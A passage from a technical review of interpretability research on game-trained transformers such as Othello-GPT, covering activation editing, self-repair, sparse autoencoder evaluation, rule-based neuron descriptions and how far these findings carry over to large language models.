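They chose the strength of their edits by trial and error. Much weaker edits had little or no effect, and edits ten times as strong made the network output nonsense. Davis and Sukthankar (2025), in *Scaling Effects on Latent Representation Edits in GPT Models (Student Abstract)*, found that the strength should fall exponentially with the length of the input to keep the output valid. Chawla and colleagues used a single, untuned strength for their board edits. If their steering towards DelFlank also kept one strength throughout the game, that could explain part of its decline by move 30.

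### Later layers can undo an edit

In an example from Li and colleagues, a network corrected an edit that flipped the disc on C4 in the activations at layer 5. By the next layer, their probe read the original colour again. When they repeated the edit in later layers, the correction stopped. This supports editing many layers at once, as Chawla and colleagues did when they edited the board in all eight. But such edits can't show where the network uses the board, and they may force a prediction that no single change would produce.

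Some single-layer edits may also fail because later layers correct them. Those layers still have access to the original moves, so they could recompute the game's identity after an edit at layer 2. The network may therefore use this information earlier, even though early steering between Othello and NoMidFlip failed.

The method of editing also matters. In a variant where players may place a disc next to any of their own, Brodjian and colleagues could hardly steer the board with a linear probe, which scored +0.35 on their scale from −1 to +1. A small network trained to turn a board directly into an activation vector scored +0.66, so the board was editable, but the probe's directions were a poor way to edit it. In their Othello variant without flips, probes decoded the board perfectly but every edit failed. Each square in that variant always receives the same colour, so the network need not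 represent colour separately from position.

*The Hydra Effect* (2023) describes a related problem with removing parts of a network. When one attention layer of a language model is removed, another layer compensates. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, measured this for individual heads. If a head directly adds 0.5 to the score of the correct token, but removing it lowers the score by only 0.2, the rest of the network has made up 0.3. They found such repair in many later layers, but it was incomplete and varied greatly from one token to the next.

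Some of the repair, possibly 30 per cent, came from normalisation, a step that rescales the activation vector to a standard size. Removing a component usually shrinks the vector, so the rescaling amplifies what is left. Setting a head's output to zero can distort this step especially strongly, and zeroing one head sometimes raised the correct token's score. Chawla and colleagues removed components by setting their outputs to zero. Their results could understate the circuit's importance if layers 6 to 8 compensate for its loss, or overstate it if the zeros disrupt unrelated computation.

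### Controls for a causal claim

Each claim about the circuit needs a control that could prove it wrong:

| Claim | Control | Result that would count against the claim |
|---|---|---|
| The network has computed the game's identity | Train a nonlinear classifier on simple summaries of the moves | The classifier matches the probe |
| The network needs the circuit | Replace its output with output from other prefixes, and do the same to components of similar size | Both replacements cause equally many wrong-game moves |
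| The circuit can select a game | Steer both ways at many strengths and score every move against the chosen game | One game's moves disappear but the other's do not gain |
| The effect is specific | Push the same components equally far along directions learned for something else | The choice of game changes just as much |
| The network normally works this way | Keep later neurons within their ordinary ranges during steering | The effect disappears |

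Researchers should also repeat the circuit search in networks trained from other seeds, and choose edit strengths using prefixes that are not in the final test.

Game suites allow a further test, because the correct odds of each game are known for every prefix. Two orders of the same moves can lead to the same pair of boards but different odds, since the odds depend on how many legal moves each game offered at each turn. Researchers could copy the circuit's output from one order to the other, so the copied activations would come from a real game. If this should raise the probability of Othello from 50 to 60 per cent, in a position with the same legal replies as the one after D2, then the probability of C4 should rise from 12.5 to 15 per cent and that of D1 should fall from 8.3 to 6.7 per cent. An edit that merely disrupted the network would be unlikely to produce both changes.

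## Testing interpretability tools against a known board

Researchers can also use a network trained on a game to test the interpretability tools themselves. A tool meant to find what a network represents should find the contents of square D4 in Othello-GPT, because edits have shown that the network uses the board to choose its moves.

In a game, researchers know the correct board after every move, but they don't know how the network computes it or what else the network tracks.

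### Looking for the board without labels

Probes need labels, so they find only properties that a researcher has thought of. A sparse autoencoder learns its directions without labels, and approximates an activation vector $x$ as

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, each $d_i$ is a direction, and $f_i(x)$ is the strength of the corresponding feature. Training reduces the reconstruction error while penalising the total strength of the features, so most features are inactive on any given input. Researchers hope that each feature then has a clear meaning, such as "D4 holds one of my discs".

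Cao and colleagues cite an early attempt from 2024 that found only 9 of 180 board features in an Othello network. All nine detected whether a square was empty, which requires no knowledge of flips. Later work raised the count to 33 by using a different autoencoder design and earlier layers.

Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 autoencoders on Othello-GPT and more than 500 on a chess network. They scored them in two ways, both based on the F1 score, which combines precision $P$ (the share of detections that are correct) with recall $R$ (the share of cases detected):

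$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

Coverage is the average, over all board properties, of the F1 score of the single feature that best detects each property. Board reconstruction first uses 1,000 games to find every feature that predicts some property with at least 95 per cent precision. On another 1,000 games, it predicts a property whenever any feature found for that property is active, then computes F1 for the resulting board.

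Suppose three features each detect "D4 is mine" in a different third of cases, depending on the arrangement of neighbouring discs. Each has perfect precision but a recall of one third, so its F1 score is 0.5, and coverage for this property is also 0.5. Together the features detect every case, so reconstruction is perfect.

The table gives the best scores for the contents of squares:

| Method | Othello coverage | Othello reconstruction | Chess coverage | Chess reconstruction |
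|---|---|---|---|---|
| Autoencoder, untrained network | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.01 |
| Autoencoder, trained network | 0.52 | 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.85 |
| Linear probe, trained network | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.98 |

Karvonen and colleagues attribute the gap between coverage and reconstruction to features that respond to combinations, such as a white pawn on e4 together with a white knight on f3.

Another reason applies to Othello. Cao and colleagues, who reused the scoring method, point out that it divides by all 192 properties but leaves the 64 for empty squares out of the total, so coverage can't exceed 128/192, or 0.667. If the published 0.52 has the same limit, the average over the 128 properties it counts is 0.78. The probe's 0.99 is above that limit and can't have come from the same calculation, so the table exaggerates the autoencoder's disadvantage.

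The same correction raises the untrained network's coverage from 0.27 to about 0.41, roughly the score of a feature that is always active. Each player owns about 27 per cent of the squares on average, so such a feature has a precision of 0.27, a recall of 1 and an F1 score of 0.42. Reconstruction avoids this problem because such a feature would fail the 95 per cent test.

*How GPT Learns Layer by Layer* (2025) is more favourable to autoencoders. It reports that they find more robust and disentangled features in an Othello network than linear probes, which mainly detect features useful for classification. The two studies don't necessarily conflict, because a probe trained to predict the contents of square D4 has an obvious advantage at that task. Autoencoders are most useful for finding properties that nobody has labelled, but neither coverage nor reconstruction measures how well they do this.

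### Scoring well on a chosen list

The larger autoencoders in these experiments have 8,192 features, but the Othello list contains only 128 properties. An autoencoder with one perfect feature for each property and 8,064 meaningless ones would score perfectly on both measures. Another might have features that match the network's representations of whole runs of discs, yet get a low coverage score because runs are not on the list. Karvonen and colleagues acknowledge that their scores depend on researchers' preconceptions.

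Some properties on a list are also easy to detect without tracking the board. The chess scores include these coverage figures:

| Property | Trained network | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|
| Player to move still has a queen | 0.96 | 0.93 |
| Player to move could give check | 0.54 | 0.52 |
| Player to move has a fork | 0.38 | 0.07 |
| Player to move is in check | 1.00 | 0.13 |

The move number predicts fairly well whether a player still has a queen, so even an untrained network scores 0.93. The perfect score for being in check doesn't show that the network works out which piece attacks the king. Chess notation marks a checking move with a plus sign, and the network could copy that sign from a few characters earlier. Comparison with an untrained network doesn't reveal this shortcut, but comparison with a classifier that only looks for the plus sign would.

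Starting positions create a similar problem. On the chess network's first layer, which contains very little information about the board, an autoencoder scored 0.52 for reconstruction when Karvonen and colleagues counted pieces still on their starting squares. It scored 0.01 when they excluded those pieces, as they did for their main results.

A known list is still useful for comparing tools. Autoencoders with 4,096 and 8,192 features scored equally well on measures that need no labels, but the larger ones scored better on coverage and reconstruction, as Karvonen and colleagues had expected.

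Researchers could also test how much the list leaves out. Karvonen and colleagues already measure how well the network predicts moves when an autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations. They could repeat this using only the features that match a listed property and setting the rest to zero. If the predictions became much worse, the network would be relying on something that the list or the autoencoder had missed. To stop developers from tuning a tool to the list, a separate group could choose the properties and reveal them only after the developers had trained the tool.

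### Detecting broken rules

Cao and colleagues tested whether they could detect illegal moves from a model's activations. This is fairly easy with labelled examples. A linear probe they trained on legal and illegal moves reached an AUROC of 0.94 on new games. AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen illegal move gets a higher score than a randomly chosen legal one, so guessing gives 0.5.

They also designed a detector that needs no examples of illegal moves. It uses the distance between the network's activation vectors after consecutive moves:

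$$d_t = \lVert z_t - z_{t-1} \rVert$$

The detector compares each distance with the usual distance at that point in legal games. It then compares the four steps starting at a suspect move with the four before that move, and gives a high score if the steps have become unusually short. To test it, Cao and colleagues replaced one move in a game with an illegal one and left the later moves unchanged. As a control, they did the same with a different legal move.

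| Method | AUROC |
|---|---|
| Angle between consecutive steps, best result | 0.57 |
| Step length in the residual stream | 0.68 |
| Step length in the best autoencoder's features | 0.75 |
| Linear probe trained on labelled moves | 0.94 |

They tried eight types of autoencoder, matched to have roughly the same number of active features, and the Gated type did best. They chose it using the same 500 games on which they scored it, so its score of 0.75 may be slightly too high.

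A more serious concern is that a simple check of the move list would beat the step-length detector on moves to occupied squares. In the residual stream, the detector scores about 0.76 on moves that trap nothing, but only 0.60 on moves to occupied squares. The latter should be the easiest to catch, because a repeated token always refers to an occupied square, so a program that only looked for repeated tokens would score 1 on them.

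Cao and colleagues divide illegal moves into six categories. Two involve occupied squares, and a third involves empty squares detached from any disc. A record of which tokens have appeared is enough to recognise all three. If the illegal test moves came equally from the six categories, a detector using only this record would catch half of them without any false alarms, giving an AUROC of 0.75, the same as the best autoencoder's. The autoencoder-based detector has the advantage of not needing the rules, but its score is not evidence that it responds to a record of who owns each disc.

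The test also uses illegal moves that the researchers inserted, most of which the network would have given a very low probability. When Othello-GPT makes an illegal move itself, it may have represented the board incorrectly, in a way that makes the move legal, so its activations might look entirely normal. Cao and colleagues already have 115 games in which the network made its own illegal moves, and these would provide a better test.

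The detector is harder to use in practice because the network rarely makes illegal moves. At the threshold Cao and colleagues chose for the residual stream, it catches 66 per cent of illegal moves and wrongly flags 32 per cent of legal ones. If 0.13 per cent of moves are illegal, roughly the network's rate, only about one flag in 370 would be correct. Cao and colleagues also did not test whether changing the step length, or pushing the activations towards a rule violation, affects the network's predictions.

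### Describing neurons by rules

Finding a board in the activations doesn't explain how the network computes it. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) studied that computation by describing individual MLP neurons. For each neuron, they trained a decision tree to predict its activation from the board, the latest move and the discs that had just flipped. A decision tree makes a prediction through a series of yes-or-no tests, with each result determining the next test.

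Each path through the tree that ends in a high activation gives a rule. For example, a neuron might be active when C3 is empty, D4 is "theirs" and E5 is "mine", which is enough to make C3 a legal move. If several paths lead to high activations, the neuron's description joins their rules with "or".

In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in activation for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The other neurons may still follow rules. Each path through a tree has at most four questions, but a move that traps three discs depends on five squares: the empty one, the three with the trapped discs and the one with the disc at the far end. These trees can't fully describe a neuron that detects this pattern.

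Singh and colleagues then replaced the well-described neurons with the trees' predictions. The network still predicted legal moves accurately, but its accuracy dropped sharply when they removed the neurons or fixed them at their average activation. The trees therefore capture much of what these neurons contribute.

A more specific test used two patterns for each square, either of which makes a move there legal. One pattern was diagonal and the other ran along a row or column. Singh and colleagues switched off the neurons whose rules matched one pattern, and compared positions where only that pattern was present with positions where only the other was. These are the results for the 48 squares outside the central four-by-four area:

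| Effect on the legal move | Matching pattern | Other pattern | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average fall in probability | 0.062 | 0.031 | 2.0 |
| Falls below 10% of its original probability | 34.4% | 7.9% | 4.4 |
| Falls below 5% | 23.9% | 4.0% | 6.0 |
| Falls below 1% | 7.7% | 0.76% | 10.1 |

Their summary describes the effect as about 5 to 10 times stronger for the matching pattern. That figure depends on the measure and on leaving out the 12 playable squares around the centre. With all 60 squares, the ratios range from 1.8 to 3.9. The effect is real, but in about two-thirds of the matching cases the move kept at least a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also help to find it.

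Singh and colleagues also graded the trees by whether they selected the same squares as linear probes applied to each neuron's input weights, treating the probes' selections as the ground truth. But the game doesn't determine what an individual neuron should respond to, so this measures agreement between two tools that could both be wrong.

### A board built from local rules

Singh and colleagues built on the 2024 student report that Mitchell describes. That report attributes Othello-GPT's play to many local heuristics. Its example neuron responds to a move at A4 when B4 and C4 are occupied, and shifts the network's record of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs".

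This rule is sometimes wrong. Suppose Black plays A4 when B4 is already black and C4 is white. Black traps nothing along this line, so C4 stays white. White moves next, so C4 counts as "mine". The neuron still pushes C4 towards "theirs", and other neurons have to correct the mistake.

Such rules are compatible with the claim that the network has a model of the board. The neuron in the example changes the same board representation that probes read, and neurons in layers 5 and 6 then respond to patterns on that board that make moves legal. The network can therefore use one set of local rules to compute the board and another to find legal moves on it.

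This also fits the original experiment in which the network handled edited boards that no legal game can produce. Whether a move is legal depends only on the lines running out from its square. Each line on an impossible board can still be familiar, so a collection of local rules could find the right moves.

An ordinary program flips discs one move at a time, making up to 59 updates in sequence. Othello-GPT has only eight layers, so it has to do much of this work in parallel. Even a systematic method might therefore look like a large collection of separate checks when researchers examine one neuron at a time.

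The two accounts would conflict if local rules could produce legal moves without using the board representation. The successful edits make it unlikely that local rules alone explain the legal moves. Singh and colleagues looked for a second record of the board by removing the probe's directions from the activations and training a new probe. Accuracy fell from 99.4 to 33 per cent, and they conclude that the representation is unique. But guessing the most common state of each square at each turn would score about 62 per cent. The new probe was therefore either badly fitted or scored differently, and the result is weak evidence that no second record exists.

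A more useful test checks whether the network applies the same rule in different places. Othello's board is symmetrical, so researchers could train the network on games with no captures of four or more discs along one edge, but with such captures along the other three. A network that learned a general method should handle the missing captures in a test, while one that learned separate rules for each location should often fail.

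Local rules also may not explain other game networks. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues report in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* that Leela Chess Zero, a strong chess engine, internally represents the best future moves, and that these representations are crucial to its output in some positions. Looking ahead helps Leela choose good moves, but it would not help Othello-GPT, which only predicts random legal moves.

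### A more compact description of the board

Ordinary linear probes leave open whether "D4 is mine" and "E4 is mine" have anything in common. Lee and colleagues looked for such shared structure with their tensor product probe, which converts the network's activations into a matrix $B$. It scores each combination of a square's vector $r_s$ and a content's vector $f_c$ as

$$\ell_{s,c} = r_s^\top B f_c$$

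The probe classifies each square as the content with the highest score. With 52 numbers for each square and two for each content, it has 56,582 parameters, compared with 98,304 for the linear probes, and is 99 per cent accurate. A standard compression of the linear directions to about the same number of parameters was only 85 per cent accurate, so the probe's accuracy is not simply due to those directions being easy to compress.

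Editing the board through this description also changed the network's moves as expected, with almost no errors. But Lee and colleagues say they are not claiming that the network itself uses separate vectors for squares and contents. The edits show that the directions affect the moves, as ordinary linear probes had already shown, but not that the network computes those directions by combining two parts.

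The square vectors reflect the layout of the board. About 60 per cent of the vectors' nearest neighbours belong to squares that touch theirs on the board. The number of rows and columns between two squares accounts for 54 per cent of the variation in how similar their vectors are.

To check whether the probe itself creates this pattern, Lee and colleagues built artificial activations. They gave each combination of square and content its own random vector, then added the vectors for each real board. The random vectors contain no information about which squares are neighbours, yet a probe trained on these activations produced vectors with an $R^2$ of 0.24. When they also replaced the real boards with random ones, the figure fell to 0.03. Some of the apparent geometry therefore comes from regularities in Othello positions, such as discs of one colour tending to occur together, rather than from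 the network.

### Networks built from known programs

The artificial code is useful because Lee and colleagues chose the representation themselves. Tracr, which David Lindner and colleagues introduced in 2023, extends this idea to the whole computation. It compiles a written program into a transformer's weights, so researchers know the algorithm as well as the correct output.

| Test case | What researchers know | What remains uncertain |
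|---|---|---|
| Network trained on Othello | the correct board and legal moves | the algorithm and most internal features |
| Artificial activations | how each board property is encoded | whether trained networks use a similar code |
| Compiled network | the algorithm and its intermediate steps | whether a tool also works on trained weights |

Singh and colleagues object that handcrafted networks don't reveal how ordinary training solves a task. Compiled weights may also be unusually tidy, so a tool could succeed on them and fail on a trained network. But when a tool fails on a compiled network, researchers can identify exactly which step it missed. When a tool doesn't find a feature in Othello-GPT, the tool might have missed it, or the network might not use it.

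The same uncertainty applies to claims about mechanisms, such as the circuit that Chawla and colleagues identified for choosing between two games. The rules determine which game is possible after each move, but not which attention head or MLP should compute it.

Compiled networks could help settle what decision trees reveal about Othello-GPT. Researchers could write two programs that predict the same moves on a small Othello board, one that applies a single line-checking procedure everywhere and one that stores separate rules for each square, and compile each into a network. If decision trees fitted to both networks yielded collections of local rules, finding such rules in Othello-GPT would be poor evidence about which kind of algorithm it had learned.

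## What carries over to large language models

Compiled networks and Othello networks interest researchers mainly as stand-ins for large language models. Li and colleagues chose a board game because they wanted a more controlled setting than natural language for studying how language models work. How much researchers can learn from a stand-in depends on what they want to conclude about large language models.

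### Four kinds of conclusion

A toy result (one from a small network on a simplified task) can prove that something is possible. Othello-GPT proves that a transformer trained only to predict the next token can build a record of a hidden state and use it, provided that the probes beat a suitable baseline and editing the record changes the network's predictions as expected. But one network can't show how common such records are in larger models.

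Researchers can also use toy networks to test a tool, by applying it to a network for which they know part of the answer and checking whether the tool finds it. Failures carry over to large models better than successes do. If a tool gets a known board wrong, it needs fixing before anyone trusts it elsewhere. But a tool that finds a board's 64 squares might still miss most of what a much larger network represents, so researchers need to test it further before relying on it, using larger networks where they have planted the right answer or can compute it.

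Synthetic games can also suggest hypotheses about language models. In MetaOthello, a few components in the network's middle layers determined which of two sets of rules it applied. Researchers could look for similar components in a language model processing the date 05/06, which means 5 June in Britain and May 6 in the United States. Both readings use the same tokens, and the surrounding text can make one more likely. A date such as 13/06 has only one valid reading. The MetaOthello result makes this worth testing, but only the test would provide evidence about how language models read dates.

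The most ambitious use of a result from synthetic games is to support a direct claim about large models, for example that they use one shared world model across all the contexts they handle. Such a claim needs measurements on several large models, with controls as strict as those in the games. The game result only gives a reason to expect one outcome over another.

### Differences that could change the result

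| | Game suites | Large language models |
|---|---|---|
| Rule systems | two, written out in full | very many, mostly unwritten and overlapping |
| Share of the training data | equal | very unequal and largely unknown |
| Next token | every legal move equally likely | depends on what writers prefer to say |
| Vocabulary | about 60 tokens | tens of thousands of tokens or more, many with related meanings |
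| Size | about 25 million weights | often billions of weights |
| Starting point for a new task | random weights | weights already trained on text |

The unequal shares probably matter most for findings about conflicting rules. In an equal mixture, tracking both boards while either game is possible greatly improves a network's predictions. If an unusual rule instead applies in one text out of 10,000, ignoring it until a cue points to it changes the probability of any next token by at most one part in 10,000. Training then does little to favor keeping a second state ready, although it still favors building one when a cue appears.

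Ordinary text follows so many unwritten rules that nobody can compute the correct next-word probabilities for it. As a result, there is no equivalent of the alpha score and no exact value for the odds that a given convention applies. Researchers can recover some of this precision by writing their own test texts, but they still don't know what text the model was trained on.

### Othello in larger networks

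The basic Othello result does not depend on one small network. For *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard trained seven kinds of language model on Othello, from GPT-2 to versions of LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5 with 7 billion weights. They trained each kind from random weights and again from weights already trained on text. This table averages the seven models' rates of illegal top-ranked moves on random games:

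| Training games | From random weights | Pretrained on text | Models that did worse when pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 53.6% | 63.7% | 6 of 7 |
| 20,000 | 31.2% | 34.6% | 6 of 7 |
| 200,000 | 17.1% | 28.1% | 7 of 7 |
| 2 million | 10.3% | 11.3% | 5 of 7 |
| Nearly 24 million | below 0.1% | below 0.1% | – |

Pretraining usually slowed learning, but the difference disappeared with enough training games. Yuan and Søgaard suggest that knowledge of language may interfere with learning the structure of the game. The slowdown could also come from their use of default training settings throughout, since settings that suit random weights may not suit pretrained ones.

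These results extend the proof of possibility to other architectures and sizes. They reveal little about what a language model learns from text, because the models learned Othello from millions of games written in a vocabulary of 60 words. With that vocabulary, even a model that had read a lot about Othello would have had little chance to use that knowledge.

When the fully trained models had to produce two moves in a row, their error rates were between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent. These rates are puzzlingly high, because two moves with an error rate below 0.1 per cent each should go wrong less than 0.2 per cent of the time. The original Othello-GPT also finished every game legally when it played its own top-ranked moves. The difference may come from how Yuan and Søgaard generated or scored the second move.

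They also fitted a linear map from the vectors in one model's last layer to those in another's and found average similarities between 69 and 97 per cent. They regard this as considerably stronger evidence for a world model than the earlier probes. But they compared models trained from random weights on only 20,000 games. On random games, those models' top-ranked moves were illegal 24 to 38 per cent of the time, so the similarity can't come from a shared and accurate board alone. Part of it may reflect simpler information, such as the move number or which squares are occupied, and a comparison with untrained networks would show how much.

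### Probe floors outside games

Methods have carried over more directly than findings. Garg applied the floor test to three well-known claims about language models as well as to Othello. The floors came from the wording of the input, in the form of short runs of letters or words. The figures for places are R² and the others are accuracies:

| What the probe reads | Floor from wording | Published probes |
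|---|---|---|
| Coordinates of places worldwide | 0.61 | recover 63–77% of the range above the floor |
| Coordinates of places in the United States | 0.46 | recover 63–77% of the range above the floor |
| Locations within New York City | 0.33 | 0.22 and 0.36 |
| Truth of translations, after training on number comparisons | 0.49 | 0.97 |
| Age, gender, education and status of a user | 0.92–0.98 | 0.94–0.98 |

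The spelling of a place name predicts its location surprisingly well, probably because it reflects the local language. Probes of Llama-2 still do much better than spelling alone for the world and the United States, which supports Gurnee and Tegmark's claim that the model represents the coordinates of places at those scales. The results for New York don't support the claim. The probe of the 7-billion-weight model scores below the floor set by spelling, and the probe of the 70-billion-weight model scores within that floor's margin of error. The New York probes may rely only on borough names and street numbers.

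Marks and Tegmark trained probes to tell true statements from false ones. The floor for these probes depends on which statements they are tested on. On statements that one number is larger or smaller than another, a classifier that uses only the wording is right at least 97 per cent of the time, so a high probe score there is little evidence that the probe detects truth. When the same classifier is trained on these comparisons and tested on Spanish–English translations, it does no better than chance. The probes reach 0.97 on the same transfer, which is 94 per cent of the way from chance to a perfect score.

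This rules out wording as the explanation, but not every alternative to truth. For example, a probe might track how likely a statement is to appear in ordinary text, which a floor built from short runs of words wouldn't detect. Researchers would have to test for that with true statements that rarely appear in text, or false ones that often do.

The user-attribute probes are the clearest case of impressive scores that provide little evidence. Chen and colleagues trained them on role-played conversations that language models generated, with text meant to reveal the attribute. Garg concludes that the scores can neither establish nor rule out that Llama-2-Chat represents its users. The wording classifier's accuracy fell to between 0.76 and 0.90 when it was trained on conversations written by GPT-3.5 and tested on ones written by Llama-2-Chat. Testing the probes the same way would be a harder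 test and would leave more room to detect anything they pick up beyond wording.

The exact ceiling available in Othello did not carry over, because nobody knows the best possible score from a place name. Garg set this ceiling to 1, which can only make the probes look worse.

### Rules changed in the prompt

Language models can meet a changed rule without any further training, because a prompt can state it. Addition in base 9 is one such change: 27 plus 62 makes 100. Wu, Qiu and colleagues (2023), in *Reasoning or Reciting?*, gave several models altered versions of familiar tasks and compared the scores with those on the normal versions. *A Survey of Reasoning with Foundation Models* (2023), which counts 11 such tasks and lists GPT-4, Claude and PaLM-2 among the models tested, writes a task as a function

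$$f_w : X \to Y$$

where $w$ is the set of assumptions about the world that turns a question in $X$ into an answer in $Y$. The test keeps $f$ and changes $w$, much as a rule variant keeps the board and changes the update rule.

The models did substantially worse on the altered versions but mostly stayed above chance. Wu and colleagues separately checked whether each model had understood the altered condition. GPT-4 usually passed, so misreading the instructions doesn't explain most of its decline.

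These scores don't contradict MetaOthello, because the models learned their two sets of rules differently. A MetaOthello network saw 20 million games of each kind. GPT-4 had presumably seen vast amounts of ordinary arithmetic and much less in base 9, and was then given one instruction in a prompt. The suites have tested only whether a model can learn two rule systems thoroughly, which is a different ability from applying one on request.

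Researchers could make synthetic games more like the language-model case by starting each game with a token that names it and making one game very rare, say one in 10,000. The token would specify which rules apply, as an instruction does. If the network still tended to make the common game's moves, it would reproduce GPT-4's difficulty in a setting where researchers can compute the right answer.

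### Names that already mean something

Blocksworld is a planning puzzle in which a program has to rearrange stacks of blocks. Mystery Blocksworld has the same states and moves, but every action and property has an uninformative name. Some early language models could not solve a single task with such names, according to Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025), in *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, who then tested newer models on 360 fresh tasks from Blocksworld and seven other puzzles. They ran each task once with its normal names and once with random strings:

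| Solver | Solved with normal names | Solved with random names | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 | −6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 233 | 203 | −13% |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 | −26% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 161 | 142 | −12% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 157 | 93 | −41% |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 | −100% |
| Scorpion Maidu, a conventional planner | 234 | 234 | 0% |

The best models no longer fail as the early ones did. Gemini 3.1 Pro solves nearly as many randomly renamed tasks as a prize-winning planner does. But every language model that solved any tasks solved fewer when the names were changed, and Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote much longer reasoning on the renamed tasks, sometimes reaching its limit of 65,536 tokens.

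In its reasoning, Gemini 3.1 Pro also regularly identified Blocksworld, Sokoban, Floortile and Transport despite the random names, but never the other four puzzles. Recognition doesn't seem to have helped much overall. With random names, the model solved seven fewer tasks both on the puzzles it recognised (97, down from 104) and on those it didn't (134, down from 141). On Transport it solved four more tasks with random names than with normal ones, so differences of a few tasks may be chance.

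*When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs* (Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi, 2026) gradually renamed Blocksworld's properties, which leaves every shortest plan unchanged. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5 per cent with the normal names to 40.0 per cent with all of them replaced. The language model never refused a task, but it wrote more malformed actions and more actions that broke the rules. Renaming gradually is useful because a steady decline is harder to attribute to one unlucky name.

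Renaming tests something different in a pretrained model than in mOthello or Iago, where the tokens mean nothing to the network before training. A pretrained model already associates "clear" and "holding" with things that people do to objects. Random strings remove those hints, require the model to keep looking up what each string stands for, and may take up more tokens. Any of these could lower the score.

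Researchers could help separate the two explanations by adding a condition that swaps the familiar names, so that "stack" means unstack and the reverse. If the model did much worse than with random strings, the old meanings would be interfering. If it did about as well, the problem would more likely be looking up definitions.

None of these scores show whether a model represents the same blocks in the same way under both sets of names. To find out, researchers would have to repeat mOthello's cross-probe test by training a probe on activations from normally named tasks and applying it to activations from renamed ones.

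### Chess and tic-tac-toe in pretrained models

Developers have also trained language models on chess and presented high scores as evidence of understanding. For *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) built a simple competitor, KinGPT, with 25 million weights and trained it only on written positions paired with their best moves. KinGPT's best version chose a correct move in 84.6 per cent of 600 positions from checkmate puzzles, compared with 27.9 per cent for ChessGPT-Base, which has 3 billion weights. KinGPT also scored 70.3 per cent on 20 types of puzzle, compared with 53.6 per cent for C1-4B, which has 4 billion weights. However, Tang had to take C1-4B's results from its developers, who used a different sample of puzzles.

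Tang concludes that pattern matching largely explains the larger models' results. KinGPT serves as a behavioural baseline, because a puzzle score that it can beat doesn't require broad knowledge of chess or language. But the comparison can't establish how KinGPT or the larger models find their moves. Nobody examined KinGPT's internals, and Mészáros and colleagues' chess network, which also learned only from strong moves, handled kinds of position that were missing from its training data.

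The prompt tests are more direct evidence of brittleness. ChessGPT's developers reported that the model's accuracy rose from 26.5 to 71.4 per cent when the prompt included an evaluation of the position. In Tang's test it rose only from 27.9 to 30.5 per cent. Including the evaluation raised the share of legal moves from 5.5 to 20.0 per cent in one general-purpose model and lowered it from 19.3 to 3.1 per cent in another of the same size.

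Tang also argues that whether a model makes legal moves depends largely on the kind of positions it was trained on. A version of KinGPT trained on puzzles made legal moves 98.5 per cent of the time, compared with 28.3 per cent for one trained on games between chess engines. But the puzzle set had 244 times as many positions, so the amount of data could explain the gap.

Nagar and Tan (2026), in *Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?*, examined the internals of three pretrained models with 0.5 to 1.5 billion weights. They trained the models on tic-tac-toe with reinforcement learning, rewarding good moves rather than giving examples to copy. Before training, the models found the best move at most 8 per cent of the time, even when they had to follow the required answer format. Afterwards they found it 27 to 76 per cent of the time, depending on the model and settings. Replacing X and O with random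 characters lowered accuracy slightly. Drawing the board in characters instead of describing it in words lowered the best model's accuracy from 73 to 44 per cent.

Training hardly changed what probes could read from the best model. Before training, probes could already tell perfectly whose turn it was, how far the game had gone and whether the board was legal. The probe for the strategic situation, such as a need to block, scored 0.86 both before and after training, where 0.5 is chance. Nagar and Tan conclude that training made some existing information more prominent and added no new concepts.

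The probe's perfect score for legality should be compared with a simple baseline. Tic-tac-toe has 19,683 ways to fill the board with X, O and blanks, and 5,478 of them can occur in play. About 96 per cent of the others have the wrong numbers of Xs and Os, so counting the symbols would score about 0.98 on a fair sample of illegal boards. The perfect score is therefore almost no evidence that the model has learned the rules.

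Nagar and Tan looked for where the model chooses its move by copying activations from one board to another with a different best move. Copying at layer 25 of 28 produced the first board's best move in 66 of 100 cases, compared with 12 when the activations came from an unrelated board. Copying at layers 13, 17 or 21 had no effect. In Othello networks, however, single edits work best in the middle layers. This may be because the tic-tac-toe prompt describes the whole board. Later layers can still use that description from earlier positions in the prompt, so editing only the last position at an earlier layer may not change the move.

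The conclusion about concepts also has a gap, which Nagar and Tan acknowledge. These models write out reasoning before they move, but the probes read only the end of the prompt. A model could work out a threat while writing, and the probes would miss it. Othello-GPT can't do this, because it must predict each move without writing anything first.

### Features shared between languages

The closest counterpart to relabelled games is a model that reads several human languages. Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, asks whether a separate "French Claude" and "Chinese Claude" run in parallel or share a core. The Othello and Iago experiments leave this question open, because a rotation can fit either two separate copies or one shared representation.

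Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues traced computations in Claude 3.5 Haiku and found features shared between English, French and Chinese (*On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, 2025). Language-specific features lie mostly near the input and output, and shared ones mostly in the middle layers. In a task about opposites, the researchers could separately change the operation (from antonym to synonym), the word it applied to, or the language of the answer. According to *On the Biology of a Large Language Model – Review*, a reader's summary of the paper, the intervention strength needed for such a change was consistent between languages.

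This is stronger evidence of sharing than a good rotation, because the same features respond in each language and the same edits work. It meets the strict standard that mOthello's networks met only when their vocabularies shared enough tokens. Human languages share many tokens, including numerals, names and punctuation, so we would expect alignment based on the mOthello results. But the alignment could also arise because human languages describe the same world and training text includes translations. Claude's shared features are therefore consistent with the anchor explanation but don't confirm it.

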